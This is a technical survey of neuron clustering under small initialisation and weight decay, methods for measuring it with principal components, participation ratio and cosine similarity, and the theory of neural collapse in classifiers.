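Chen and Luo (2024), in *On the Dynamics of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, extended the first-order argument to networks with two hidden layers and a smooth activation function. Such a network computes a·σ(W₂σ(W₁x)), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. If σ has slope 1 at zero and the weights are small, early training increases

E = a·W₂W₁D, with D = (1/n) Σₖ yₖ xₖ.

The gradient of E with respect to each row of W₁ is a multiple of D, so the first-layer neurons move only along the line through D, as tanh neurons do in a two-layer network.

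In a three-layer network, the weights grow much more slowly at first, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the product of two other small weights. The initial plateau lasts for a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the initial scale of the weights, so making the initial weights 1,000 times smaller makes the plateau about 1,000 times longer. In a two-layer network, the same change adds only 6.9/|D| units of time.

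Chen and Luo prove that in this simplified model the weights reach infinite size in finite time from almost every starting point. The model stops describing a real network before then, because the network's output is no longer small. The total weight size can also become infinite while some neurons' weight vectors stay short and unaligned. To rule this out, they assume that at some point in training every neuron contributes positively to E and the weight vectors that produce any two contributions in the same layer form an acute angle. In the simplified model, this condition persists once it holds, and the weight vector of every first-layer neuron then grows without limit along D.

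No one has proved that training reaches this condition. Chen and Luo tested it by training a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 100 samples of tanh(x). The first-layer neurons aligned with the line through D at the end of a long plateau. The measure of how nearly the condition held rose overall but sometimes fell.

Neurons can also change direction before they grow at later stages of training. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) trained three-layer networks with ten neurons per hidden layer and tracked them near a saddle point, where some weights were still tiny. These weights stayed small while their directions converged, both with a square activation function and with ReLU, which the paper's theorem does not cover.

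### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network slides small weight patterns, called kernels, across an image. Xu, Zhang and Zhou cite a theoretical analysis of early clustering in two-layer convolutional networks and report their own experiments. They trained one such network on MNIST, with a single convolutional layer of 32 tanh kernels, each 3×3 pixels, and initial weights of about 10⁻⁸. By the time the network classified every training image correctly, the kernels had gathered near two opposite directions. The first-order argument predicts this pattern for the start of training, and here it lasted until the end.

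They also examined ResNet-18, a network with 17 convolutional layers, after standard training on the ImageNet photo collection. Its kernels clustered in the last convolutional layer but much less in the first. They examined only one trained model and ran no comparison to identify the cause.

Chen and Luo's 2025 two-stage analysis of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, covers training from small weights. Xu, Lin and colleagues describe the corresponding theory for weight decay as open. They trained two small transformers from identical starting weights, one without weight decay and one with a coefficient of 0.8. The task was to add two constants to a number, with a token indicating each constant. A transformer's query and key matrices produce a query vector and a key vector for each token, and the inner products between queries and keys determine how strongly tokens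 influence each other. With decay, the rows of both matrices aligned in groups, and the network was much more accurate on two pairs of constants that it had never seen together. Xu, Zhang and Zhou found a similar pattern on this kind of task when they reduced the starting weights instead.

Neither comparison shows that clustering caused the better generalisation, since weight decay and smaller starting weights change much else about training. Row directions also mean something different in the query and key matrices than in a ReLU layer. Rotating all queries and keys in the same way changes the row directions but leaves every inner product unchanged. The attention pattern therefore depends on the product of the two matrices, and clustered rows are not redundant in the way clustered ReLU neurons are.

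## Measuring the clustering with principal components

With two-dimensional inputs, a plot of the neuron directions shows whether they cluster. If the teacher is linear, the cosine between each neuron and the teacher's line shows this in any number of dimensions. Most trained networks have high-dimensional inputs and no known teacher, so researchers often use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It is quick and does not require guessing where the clusters are, but it measures how many dimensions the vectors occupy, which can be more or fewer than the number of clusters.

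### From eigenvalues to a single number

Take N vectors and subtract their mean from each. The covariance matrix holds the average product of every pair of coordinates. Its eigenvectors are the principal components, and its eigenvalues ℓ₁ ≥ ℓ₂ ≥ … are the variances along them. The explained variance of the first k components is their share of the total variance. The participation ratio turns the whole list of eigenvalues into one number:

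PR = (Σᵢ ℓᵢ)² / Σᵢ ℓᵢ²

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR is k. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes PR as a soft count of the non-zero eigenvalues. A tiny extra eigenvalue raises the rank of the matrix by one but hardly changes PR.

Suppose d = 5, half of a layer's neurons point near (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and half point near the opposite direction, with independent noise of variance 0.01 in every coordinate. The noise tilts a typical neuron by about 11 degrees. The variance is 1.01 along the first axis and 0.01 along each of the other four. The first component therefore explains 1.01/1.05 = 96.2% of the variance, and

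PR = 1.05² / (1.01² + 4 × 0.01²) = 1.08.

Both numbers correctly indicate that the neurons lie close to a single line.

Another common summary is the number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance. It can differ greatly from PR when there are many small eigenvalues. With one eigenvalue of 1 and a hundred of 0.01, PR is about 4, but reaching 90% takes 81 components. Both numbers are correct, but results stated in one measure can't be compared with results in the other.

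### Choosing the vectors

For neuron directions, N = m and each vector has d coordinates. For hidden representations, N = n and each vector has m coordinates. The two analyses can give different results for the same network. Suppose a layer has learned a linear function with two tight, opposite clusters of equal total size, and the inputs are Gaussian. The neuron directions have a PR of 1. Each sample activates one cluster or the other, so the hidden representations lie along two rays at right angles. Their first component explains 73% of the variance, and their PR is 1.64. The samples spread continuously along the rays and do not form clusters.

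The rows of the weight matrix W (neurons) and its columns (feature embeddings) are easy to confuse. Without centring or normalising, the eigenvalues come from WᵀW if the rows are the data and from WWᵀ if the columns are. These two matrices always have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so the PR of the neurons' raw weight vectors is identical to the PR of the feature embeddings, even if the neurons cluster and the embeddings don't.

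An analysis of directions should leave out neurons that are inactive on every training sample, because training never changes their directions. These neurons can also look like a cluster. In the four-sample weight decay experiment by Xu, Lin and colleagues, a neuron is inactive on every sample exactly when its direction lies within 45 degrees of (0, −1), so the inactive neurons would appear as a loose group that reflects only where the inputs are.

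If a neuron has a constant term, the weight vector should include it. The neurons max(0, x − 1/3) and max(0, x + 1/3) have the same weight on x, so their cosine similarity is 1 when the constant terms are left out. Including them lowers the cosine to 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees, which reflects the different positions of the neurons' kinks.

### Centring and normalising

Normalising means dividing each weight vector by its length. Without this step, a weight vector ten times as long as another counts a hundred times as much in the covariance, so a few long vectors can produce a single dominant component even when the rest point in many different directions. But normalising also makes tiny neurons count as much as dominant ones. A useful compromise is to normalise the vectors but weight each neuron by |aⱼ||wⱼ|, the size of its contribution. If the weighted and unweighted results differ, the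 long and short vectors are arranged differently.

Centring means subtracting the mean vector. This makes little difference for two equal opposite clusters, because their mean is close to zero, but for a single tight cluster it removes the direction the neurons share. If the noise is the same as before but all the neurons point near (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), then without centring one eigenvalue is 1.01 and the other four are 0.01, as for two opposite clusters. After centring, only the noise remains, all five eigenvalues are 0.01, and PR rises to 5, so the cluster looks like a set of vectors with no structure. If the vectors are rescaled to length one after adding the noise, the variation along the cluster's axis nearly vanishes and the centred PR is about 4, which is equally misleading.

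| Arrangement of directions | Clusters | PR without centring | PR with centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster, d = 5, noise variance 0.01 | 1 | 1.08 | 5 |
| Two opposite clusters, same noise | 2 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Three equal clusters at right angles, no noise | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Five evenly spaced directions in a plane | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Continuous even spread around a circle | none | 2 | 2 |

Centring removes one dimension from three equal clusters at right angles, because their centres span only a plane after the mean is subtracted. Centring is also a problem when clusters differ in size. If 99% of the neurons in the two-cluster example are on one side, the mean nearly coincides with the larger cluster. The first component then explains only 55% of the centred variance, and PR is 2.8, although almost every neuron still lies near the same line.

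For neuron directions, uncentred PCA is usually the better starting point because the origin is meaningful there, and opposite directions lie on the same line through it. For hidden representations, researchers usually subtract each neuron's mean activation over the samples. Chun and colleagues note that subtracting each sample's mean over the neurons instead generally gives a different dimensionality, so a report should state which mean was subtracted.

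### Counting clusters with cosines

The table shows why PR can't replace a count of clusters. Five separate directions in a plane give the same value as a continuous circle. The reason becomes clear if every vector has length one, because then

uncentred PR = 1 / (the average squared cosine over all pairs),

where the pairs include each vector with itself. PR therefore keeps one average and discards everything else about the angles.

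The two small weight matrices from the start illustrate the loss. In the matrix whose four neurons form two clusters at right angles, half of the squared cosines are 1 and half are 0. In the altered matrix, whose four neurons all point in different directions within the same plane, a quarter are 1, half are 0.5 and a quarter are 0. The average is 0.5 for both matrices, so both have a PR of 2.

The components don't have to point at clusters either, because they are always at right angles to each other and clusters can be at any angle. For two equal clusters 60 degrees apart, the first uncentred component points halfway between them, where there are no neurons.

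The remedy is to compute the cosine similarity between every pair of neurons and group the neurons by it. Xu, Zhang and Zhou recommend cosine similarity for layers whose inputs have too many dimensions to plot. If the rows and columns of the similarity matrix are sorted so that similar neurons are adjacent, clusters appear as bright blocks along the diagonal, and pairs of opposite clusters appear as off-diagonal blocks of values near −1. The sign of the similarity matters because opposite ReLU neurons can't merge.

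Whether neurons appear clustered can depend on the similarity threshold. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024) studied transformers with two to six layers and grouped neurons in the first layer's query matrix when their cosine similarity exceeded 0.7. Smaller starting weights produced clearer groups. But a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of almost 46 degrees, so two neurons can each be similar enough to a third to pass the threshold and still be at right angles to each other. The threshold would also be far too loose for inputs with few dimensions. In five dimensions, about 6% of random pairs exceed it, so each neuron in a random layer of 200 would pass the threshold with about 12 others by chance.

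Some algorithms also require the number of clusters in advance, which is usually unknown. DBSCAN avoids this by joining points that have enough close neighbours and leaving isolated points unassigned. In *Soft Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Discovery of Phases of Matter*, Beneš, Baláž and colleagues (2026) used it to group simulated states of a crystal model, with a radius of 0.01 in cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). That radius is about 8 degrees and would be a reasonable choice for neuron directions in many dimensions.

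DBSCAN would be a poor choice in two dimensions. Each of 200 random directions in a plane has about nine others within 8 degrees, so DBSCAN would link most of them into a few long arcs. Measuring each group's angular diameter reveals these chains. An arc of 100 degrees doesn't count as a cluster here, however close its neighbouring members are.

Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, performed component analysis and clustering as separate steps. They trained 20 image classifiers on different random subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and kept the first 50 principal components of each classifier's last hidden layer representations. They then computed the absolute correlation across images between each component of one network and each component of another, and grouped the components with a greedy algorithm.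 For networks trained on 45,000 images, this reduced 1,000 components to 680 groups. But the threshold was the 90th percentile of the correlations, so a fixed share of pairs passed regardless of how strong their correlations were. Running the same procedure on unrelated vectors would show how much grouping this rule produces by itself.

### What random vectors look like

Any of these numbers should be compared with its value for vectors that have no clusters. After centring, N vectors sum to zero, so they have at most N − 1 principal components with nonzero variance. Ten samples can therefore occupy at most nine dimensions in a layer of 1,000 neurons, whatever the network has learned.

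PR grows with the number of vectors well beyond this limit. For hidden representations centred around zero and of roughly equal length, Chun and colleagues derive an approximate law. If a researcher records all the neurons of a layer, it reduces to

1/PR ≈ 1/n + 1/γ,

where γ is the value that infinitely many samples would give. If γ is 50, the measured PR is about 14 with 20 samples, 33 with 100 samples and 49.5 with 5,000. A researcher who compared networks trained on 20 and 5,000 samples, and measured each on its own training set, would find a large increase in dimensionality even if the representations were identical. Measuring both on the same set of fresh inputs avoids this bias. Recording only some of the neurons adds a further term, 1 divided by their number.

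The term 1/n arises in the average of squared cosines because each vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, and these n pairs make up 1/n of all n² pairs. Chun and colleagues remove this bias by averaging only over products whose sample indices all differ, and they do the same for neuron indices if they have recorded only some of the neurons. A small bias remains because the result is still a ratio of two estimates. The corrected estimate hardly depended on the sample size, both on brain recordings and on the activations of a large language model.

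The same effect lowers PR for neuron directions. Ten random directions in five dimensions have an uncentred PR of about 3.6, and a hundred have about 4.8. A PR of 3.6 is therefore a sign of clustering in a layer of 10,000 neurons but not in a layer of ten.

The eigenvalues of random vectors are also unequal. If N vectors have D independent coordinates of variance one, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range of their eigenvalues when N and D are both large:

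from (1 − √(D/N))² to (1 + √(D/N))².

For 100 vectors in five dimensions, this range runs from about 0.60 to 1.50, even though every true variance is 1. The first component typically explains more than a quarter of the variance instead of a fifth. With 5,000 vectors, the range narrows to about 0.94 to 1.06. The law is only approximate in five dimensions, so it is safer to repeat the analysis on a few hundred sets of random vectors. For neuron directions, the best baseline is the layer's initial weights, if they were saved.

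Noise in the vectors raises PR. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) discusses this for transformers, averaging each token's representation over multiple contexts. The averages contain estimation noise that is about equally strong in all dimensions. Suppose the true representations vary along five of 500 dimensions, with variance 1 in each, and the noise has variance 0.01 in every dimension. PR then rises from 5 to 19, because the noise variances sum to 5, which equals the total variance of the true representations. The variance behind this noise differed by a factor of 700 across the study's training runs, so a comparison between runs could easily reflect the noise instead of the representations.

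The uneven spread of sample eigenvalues pushes PR in the other direction, so the sign of the total error is unknown. As a remedy, *Through the Looking Glass* splits the contexts into two halves, computes the covariance between the averages from one half and those from the other, makes that matrix symmetric, and takes its PR. Independent noise in the two halves cancels on average. Chun and colleagues correct for noise similarly, using two recordings of the same neurons and inputs.

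### Merging as a test

Angles don't show directly whether the neurons in a cluster are redundant. For ReLU neurons, merging provides a direct test. The rule behind the earlier four-neuron example is that, for any c > 0,

a₁ max(0, w·x) + a₂ max(0, c w·x) = (a₁ + c a₂) max(0, w·x).

If the directions in a cluster only nearly coincide, replacing the cluster with one neuron causes an error, which can be bounded and measured.

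Begin with the neurons in one cluster whose output weights are positive. Replace them with a single neuron that has incoming weights v = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ and output weight 1. On an input that activates all of them, the old output is Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼ·x) = v·x, the same as the new one. On an input that activates none of them, both outputs are zero. An error can occur only on inputs that activate some members of the cluster but not others. If φ is the cluster's angular diameter and is below 90 degrees, the error is at most

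½ |x| sin φ Σⱼ aⱼ|wⱼ|.

The bound holds because an input that splits the cluster must lie nearly at right angles to all its members, so each member responds to it weakly. Neurons with negative output weights must be merged separately, in the same way, because positive and negative contributions could otherwise cancel and leave v pointing away from the cluster.

For a cluster with a diameter of 5 degrees, the error is at most 4.4% of |x| times the cluster's total strength Σⱼ aⱼ|wⱼ|. For two neurons 5 degrees apart and inputs spread evenly over all directions, only 2.8% of inputs have any error. The bound rises to 22% at 26 degrees (a cosine of 0.9) and 36% at 46 degrees (a cosine of 0.7). A cosine threshold that looks strict on a heat map may therefore be too loose for replacing neurons.

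A comparison of the two networks' outputs after the merge should use both the training samples and fresh inputs. It also needs a reference for the size of the difference, such as the variance of the labels or the remaining training loss. In Boursier and Flammarion's experiment with 8,000 noisy samples, the neurons outside the clusters had fitted some of the noise. Merging the clusters and deleting all other neurons would probably raise the training loss from 0.082 to about 0.09 but hardly harm predictions on new inputs. Comparing outputs only on the training set would therefore make those neurons seem more important than they are.

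The number of neurons left after merging also needs a baseline. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, use a known result that the penalised loss of a two-layer ReLU network with weight decay, however wide the layer, has a minimiser with at most n + 1 non-zero neurons. If a layer much wider than n merges to around n neurons, that is therefore about the width this result already guarantees for some minimiser. They also analyse an example in which small starting weights lead to a fit with the fewest non-zero neurons but not the smallest weight norm. Merged width and weight norm are therefore different measures of simplicity, and the merging test covers only the width.

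The test depends on the activation function. Doubling a tanh neuron's weights doesn't double its output unless the weights are small, so two tanh neurons can merge exactly only if their weights match in both direction and length.

### How much variance matters

Studies of large networks mostly apply principal components to hidden representations, where no merging test is available. Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, asked how many components a classifier needs. Their ResNet-18 had eight main blocks of layers and classified 92.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They scaled each activation to mean zero and variance one, then projected each block's representations onto the first k components. They trained three simple classifiers on these projections: one that uses the ten nearest training images,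 one that picks the nearest class centre, and a support vector machine, which separates classes by flat boundaries.

In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough for each classifier to reach 90% of its best accuracy. In the second half of the network, the components needed to reach that level explained only 20–40% of the variance. Harley and colleagues therefore question the practice of keeping enough components to explain 90% of the variance, since most of that variance wasn't needed for classification.

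These numbers also fit the fact that clusters can outnumber the dimensions they occupy. Ten class centres at equal distances from each other span nine equal components, so two components contain 22% of the variance between classes and three contain 33%. Two or three components can still separate ten classes if the variation within each class is small, just as five directions can be distinct within a plane.

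Low-variance components may still carry useful information, however. In the early blocks, the support vector machine's accuracy kept rising as components were added, while the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy peaked at about 100 components and then fell, so the number of useful components depends on the classifier. These results come from a single trained network, and Harley and colleagues call the work preliminary.

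Ansuini and colleagues found in 2019 that the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance followed a similar pattern across layers in trained and untrained image networks. Such a pattern can come from the architecture and the inputs, so any comparison of component counts across layers should include an untrained network.

Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *When Does Depth Help?* for TabPFN-3, a pretrained transformer that reads the labelled rows of a table and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. They counted the components needed for 90% of the centred variance after each of 24 layers, on 272 classification datasets. The count rose by about 11 on average over the first ten layers, stayed nearly level until the eighteenth, and fell by about 10.6 by the last. They used the same rows at every layer within each dataset, so the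 limit of N − 1 components can't explain the rise and fall.

They also checked whether the pattern depended on the threshold or on how the representations were scaled. With thresholds of 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, the highest count was on average 2.4 to 2.5 times the first layer's count and 1.8 to 2.8 times the last layer's. On six datasets, scaling each row's representation to length one lowered these two ratios only from 4.00 and 2.41 to 3.70 and 2.35. Scaling each coordinate to variance one lowered them to 3.16 and 1.69.

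In a further check, the reported ratios after whitening are 4.00 and 2.41, identical to those for the raw representations. This result is hard to interpret because whitening normally gives every principal component the same variance, which should remove the differences that the count depends on.

With random weights, the count stayed flat across the layers on all four datasets that Gong and colleagues tested, so the rise and fall in TabPFN-3 comes from its training. This differs from the older result for image networks, so each architecture needs its own baseline. The count is also coarse when it is small. In a miniature five-layer version of the model, the whole expansion and compression was a change from one component to two and back.

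A fall in the count doesn't mean that the representations became less useful. The count dropped in the last layers of TabPFN-3, but the accuracy of a small classifier trained on the representations showed no clear change. Datasets with a larger drop in these layers also showed a larger increase in the separation between the two classes most similar to each row. Gong and colleagues report this association without claiming that one causes the other.

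### Curved representations

Principal components describe flat subspaces, but representations can lie on a curved surface. A circle has one degree of freedom, the angle, yet its PR is 2. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, found such curvature in networks trained to predict several continuous quantities. With enough weight decay, the hidden representations in the last layer collapse into a subspace with about as many dimensions as there are quantities to predict. Andriopoulos and colleagues measure this collapse by centring the representations, scaling them to length one and computing how much of each lies outside the leading components.

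One way to count degrees of freedom on a curved surface is to compare each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a k-dimensional surface with locally even density, the second distance is more than μ times the first with probability μ^(−k). For example, the second distance is more than twice the first for half of the points on a curve, but for only one in sixteen on a four-dimensional surface. Chun and colleagues caution that neighbour-based estimates are often sensitive to noise and don't measure global dimensionality.

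This method gave an intrinsic dimension of 3.6 for one collapsed network trained to predict six joint torques for a simulated running robot. Andriopoulos and colleagues then measured the error from projecting the representations onto the first k principal components of the whole set, and compared it with the error from projecting each point onto components fitted to its 64 nearest neighbours.

| Components kept | Error with global components | Error with local components |
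|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0034 | 0.000028 |
| 5 | 0.0075 | 0.000079 |
| 4 | 0.084 | 0.00035 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.0015 |

They conclude that the representations are locally flat but globally curved. Dropping the fifth component increases the global error 11-fold, which suggests that the surface bends through five dimensions even though it has only about four degrees of freedom. The much smaller local errors are weaker evidence than they appear, because neighbouring points vary less to begin with. The local errors also grow by almost the same factor from five components to four as from four to three, so they don't establish that the local dimension is four. The clearest evidence of curvature comes from two simpler robots, with two and three torques to predict, whose collapsed representations formed visibly bent one-dimensional curves.

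The curvature affects how well these networks predict. Training and test errors were both high when the representations had a lower intrinsic dimension than the targets. A representation can therefore span the right number of principal components and still have too few degrees of freedom for its task.

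## Clustering of the samples' hidden representations

The hidden representations of the n training samples can cluster by class even when the neurons point in many directions. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described the most complete form of this pattern, which they called neural collapse. They observed it in image classifiers that they kept training long after the networks had classified every training image correctly.

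### Four properties and a measure

Let C be the number of classes, and suppose every class has the same number of samples. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, define neural collapse by four properties:

1. All samples of a class have the same hidden representation, the class mean.
2. After subtracting the average of all the class means, the class means have equal lengths, and the cosine between any two of them is −1/(C − 1).
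3. The output weights for each class form a vector that points along that class's centred mean.
4. The network assigns a representation to the class whose mean is nearest.

With three classes, the cosine in the second property is −1/2, so the angle is 120 degrees. The centred means are the corners of an equilateral triangle, for example (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). Four classes give a regular tetrahedron, and the general shape is called a simplex.

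The C centred class means add up to zero, so they span at most C − 1 dimensions. When they form a simplex, their variance is spread equally across all C − 1. Under complete collapse, the centred participation ratio of the samples is therefore exactly C − 1, whatever n, d and m are.

In training, these properties hold only approximately. Researchers usually measure the first one with

NC1 = (1/C) Tr(S_W S_B†).

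Here S_W is the covariance of the representations around their own class means, and S_B is the covariance of the class means around their average. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The † denotes the pseudo-inverse, which inverts S_B only within the subspace that the centred means span. In the triangle example, S_B has variance 0.5 in both directions of the plane. If the samples scatter around their class means with variance 0.01 in every coordinate, NC1 is (0.02 + 0.02)/3, or about 0.013.

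NC1 ignores scatter at right angles to the class means. In a layer of 512 neurons with three classes, samples could spread widely in 510 dimensions without changing NC1. A value near zero shows that the classes are well separated relative to their scatter, but it doesn't prove that each class has shrunk to a point.

### A model without inputs

Most theory of neural collapse uses the unconstrained features model, which Mixon and colleagues proposed. It treats the hidden representation hₖ of each training sample as a free variable, as if the earlier layers could put it anywhere. Training then minimises

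½ Σₖ |A hₖ + b − yₖ|²

over the output weights A, the constants b and all the hₖ. The label yₖ is a list of C numbers, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere.

Mixon and colleagues analyse the start of training from small values, when the errors are close to the labels. In one part of the starting values, every hₖ is proportional to the output weights of its own class, and the output weights sum to zero over the classes. With N = n/C samples per class, this part grows like e^(√N t), while everything else grows by at most a factor of e^(1/(C√N)). That factor is 1.21 for three classes of three samples each, so the first part, which is the collapsed pattern, soon dominates. Neurons align with a linear teacher in the same way.

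In runs of this size with 15 hidden coordinates, gradient descent ended closer to exact collapse when the initial values were smaller. Mixon and colleagues prove convergence only for starting points that already have the collapsed pattern. For random starting points, they show numerically that training stays close to that pattern.

This model includes neither the inputs xₖ nor their dimension d. Five-dimensional and 5,000-dimensional inputs with the same labels give identical equations, so the model cannot predict any effect of n/d. It assumes, rather than shows, that a real network can move n samples from d dimensions to wherever the loss is lowest. It also predicts collapse when the labels are unrelated to the inputs. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) cites a 2021 experiment with random labels by Zhu and colleagues that supports this prediction.

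### When a two-layer network can collapse its samples

Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, include the input data that unconstrained-features models leave out. They study ReLU networks without constant terms, trained with a loss that penalizes the size of the output weights and hidden activations, and ask whether a collapsed network achieves the lowest possible loss.

ReLU activations are never negative, so two class means can't have a negative cosine. The best arrangement has the class means at right angles, which becomes a simplex after centring. Two vectors without negative entries are at right angles only if no entry is positive in both, so each neuron can respond to only one class. Up to scale, a neuron that responds to class c must satisfy

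w·xₖ = 1 for every sample in class c, and w·xₖ ≤ 0 for every other sample.

The first condition is that a single neuron with weight vector w can interpolate linearly, which means solving n/C equations in d unknowns. A collapsed network has the lowest loss if such a w exists for every class. Once there is one neuron for each class, the width m doesn't matter, because an extra neuron must satisfy the same equations with the same d unknowns. The penalties must also be weak enough that setting all the weights to zero isn't the best solution. For ten classes and 5,000 samples with the cross-entropy loss, the geometric mean of the two penalty coefficients must be below about 0.004.

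Hong and Ling count samples per class. In terms of the total n, their conditions are as follows.

| n/d | Limit for C = 2 | Limit for C = 10 | Does the lowest loss belong to a collapsed network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes, for any labels, if the inputs are linearly independent |
| Up to about 2C/(C + 1) | 1.33 | 1.82 | Yes, with high probability, for Gaussian clusters with any amount of noise |
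| Up to C | 2 | 10 | Yes for Gaussian clusters if the noise is small enough |
| Above C | – | – | No, except for specially arranged inputs |

In a Gaussian cluster, each input is its class centre plus independent noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. For two classes with opposite centres μ and −μ, collapse is possible in the third row if σ/|μ| is below a constant times

√((d − n/2) / (d log(n/2))).

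The permitted noise falls to zero as n/d approaches 2. With more classes, it also shrinks when the centres are nearly linearly dependent. Collapse is impossible at any n/d if some class can't be separated from the others by a flat boundary.

The second row's limit holds only for large n. With 300 samples in each of two classes, the theorem guarantees collapse only up to n/d = 1.1. Hong and Ling tested the conditions for one class directly by linear programming, on ten random datasets per setting. When the noise was strong or the two centres coincided, solutions disappeared near n/d = 1.33, as the simpler formula predicts.

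One more sample can rule out collapse. Suppose, for example, that class 1 contains (2, 1) and (1, 2), and class 2 contains their negatives. The weight vector (1/3, 1/3) gives 1 on both samples of class 1 and −1 on both samples of class 2, so collapse is possible. Adding (2, 2) to class 1 makes collapse impossible, even though the classes are as easy to separate as before. The first two samples already fix the weight vector, and it gives 4/3 on the new one.

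### From possible collapse to trained networks

These conditions concern the best solution, which gradient descent may not find. Hong and Ling trained two-layer networks on two opposite Gaussian clusters with |μ| = 1 and values of n/d from 0.5 to 1.8. At σ = 0.18, NC1 fell as d increased and ended below 10⁻⁴ at every ratio except 1.8. When σ was 0.8 or more, increasing d no longer lowered NC1. They suggest that training converged very slowly or got stuck in local minima.

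The centres differed in only one coordinate, so the added dimensions contained only noise. They still made collapse easier at σ = 0.18, because a neuron can use noise coordinates to cancel the differences between the training samples of a class. New samples have different noise, which this cancellation doesn't remove.

Collapse on the training set is therefore weak evidence that a network will predict new samples well. For two opposite clusters with little noise, Hong and Ling prove that some collapsed network with two neurons has an error rate of order 1/n². With strong noise and d well above n, every such network has a high error rate. Much of that error is unavoidable, since even the best possible classifier gets 31% of new samples wrong at σ = 2|μ|. The result therefore doesn't show that collapse makes predictions worse.

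A second hidden layer removes the limit on n/d. Hong and Ling fix the first hidden layer's weights at random values. If the inputs have length one and no two are parallel, the n output vectors of a wide enough first layer are linearly independent. The second hidden layer can then collapse them, because the first layer's width replaces d in the table.

They summarise the required width as order n log n, but their full bound multiplies this by ‖X‖⁴/λ², where ‖X‖ is the largest singular value of the input matrix and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix computed from the inputs. For inputs of length one, ‖X‖² is at least n/d, so the bound grows at least like n³ log n when d is fixed, although narrower layers may be enough. In a test on 5,000 images of clothing in ten classes, collapse became stronger as the first layer widened. At a width of 20,000, the arrangement of class means and output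 weights still differed from the ideal by a relative error of order 10⁻³.

### Rays instead of points

Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, follow the training itself. They assume orthogonally separable data, for which two-layer ReLU neurons align with the classes, and small balanced starting weights. The loss has no penalty. After training, a sample x in class c has the representation

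s_c (u_c·x) φ_c,

where u_c is the maximum-margin direction of the class, φ_c is a fixed unit vector and s_c is a positive number. The weights grow without limit, so the formula describes them after rescaling to a fixed total length. The vectors φ_c of different classes are at right angles.

Each class therefore collapses onto a ray, though its samples can lie at different distances along it. In the five-sample example, the samples of class 1 are at distances in the ratio 1 : 1 : 4/3. Dividing each representation by its length would turn every ray into a point. Min and colleagues tested this by adding the normalisation before a two-layer ReLU classifier at the end of a ResNet-18. Samples of the same class then lined up much more closely on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

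The two-class theorem places only mild conditions on the starting weights. For three or more classes, Min and colleagues assume that every neuron starts roughly aligned with one class, and they require much stricter separability. With three classes and inputs of equal length, any two samples of the same class must be less than 35 degrees apart. They expect real training doesn't need this condition. When they trained a two-layer network on the digits 0, 1 and 2, three principal components approximated the hidden representations with a relative error of about 0.2%, compared with 61% for the raw images.

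Papers disagree about whether neural collapse requires a penalty. Hong and Ling cite evidence that it does, while Min and colleagues cite work that observed collapse in networks trained without weight decay. The theorem of Min and colleagues shows that collapse onto rays doesn't require a penalty.

### More samples per dimension

Adding samples affects collapse onto rays and collapse onto points differently. If the neurons that are active on a class share a direction u, they map its samples onto a ray, at distances proportional to u·x. This does not require a limit on n/d. Orthogonal separability, however, must hold for every pair of samples, so each added sample could violate it.

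Collapse onto a point also requires u·x to be the same for every sample in the class. The network can meet this condition by fitting the noise when n/d is small, but it can't when n/d is large, so the scatter along each ray remains.

For the two opposite Gaussian clusters, with very many samples and neurons aligned with μ and −μ, the activations within a class have variance σ² around a mean of |μ| when the incoming weights are scaled to length one. NC1 is then close to σ²/(2|μ|²), and no other choice of neurons that each respond to one class gives a lower value. At σ = 0.18 this is 0.016, at least 160 times the values that Hong and Ling measured with fewer samples per dimension.

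In these two-layer networks, more samples per dimension hinder the collapse of each class to a point but help neurons cluster when the teacher is linear. Both effects occur because individual neurons lose the ability to follow the noise in particular samples as n/d grows. This removes stray neuron directions and the exact cancellation that makes a class collapse to a point.

The two-layer limit doesn't hold for deep networks. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 input coordinates each, so n/d is about 16. With five classes, a two-layer network could not collapse inputs in general position at this ratio. Yet Yang and colleagues found that NC1 became very small when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five labels. The earlier layers had already transformed the images, so the ratio at the input is a poor guide to whether a later layer can collapse them.

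### Structure inside collapsed classes

The five labels in that experiment came from merging the ten original classes in pairs, for example airplanes with dogs. Yang and colleagues found that samples from the same original class were closer to each other on average than to samples from the class it was merged with, so the original classes remained distinct and the merged classes had not shrunk to single points. This difference appeared early in training, before the merged classes drew together, and was still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

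To test how much information remained, they took the representations of each merged class, reduced them to two dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together, and split them into two groups. They then trained a linear classifier on the full representations, using the resulting ten groups as labels. It reached more than 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained with all ten labels.

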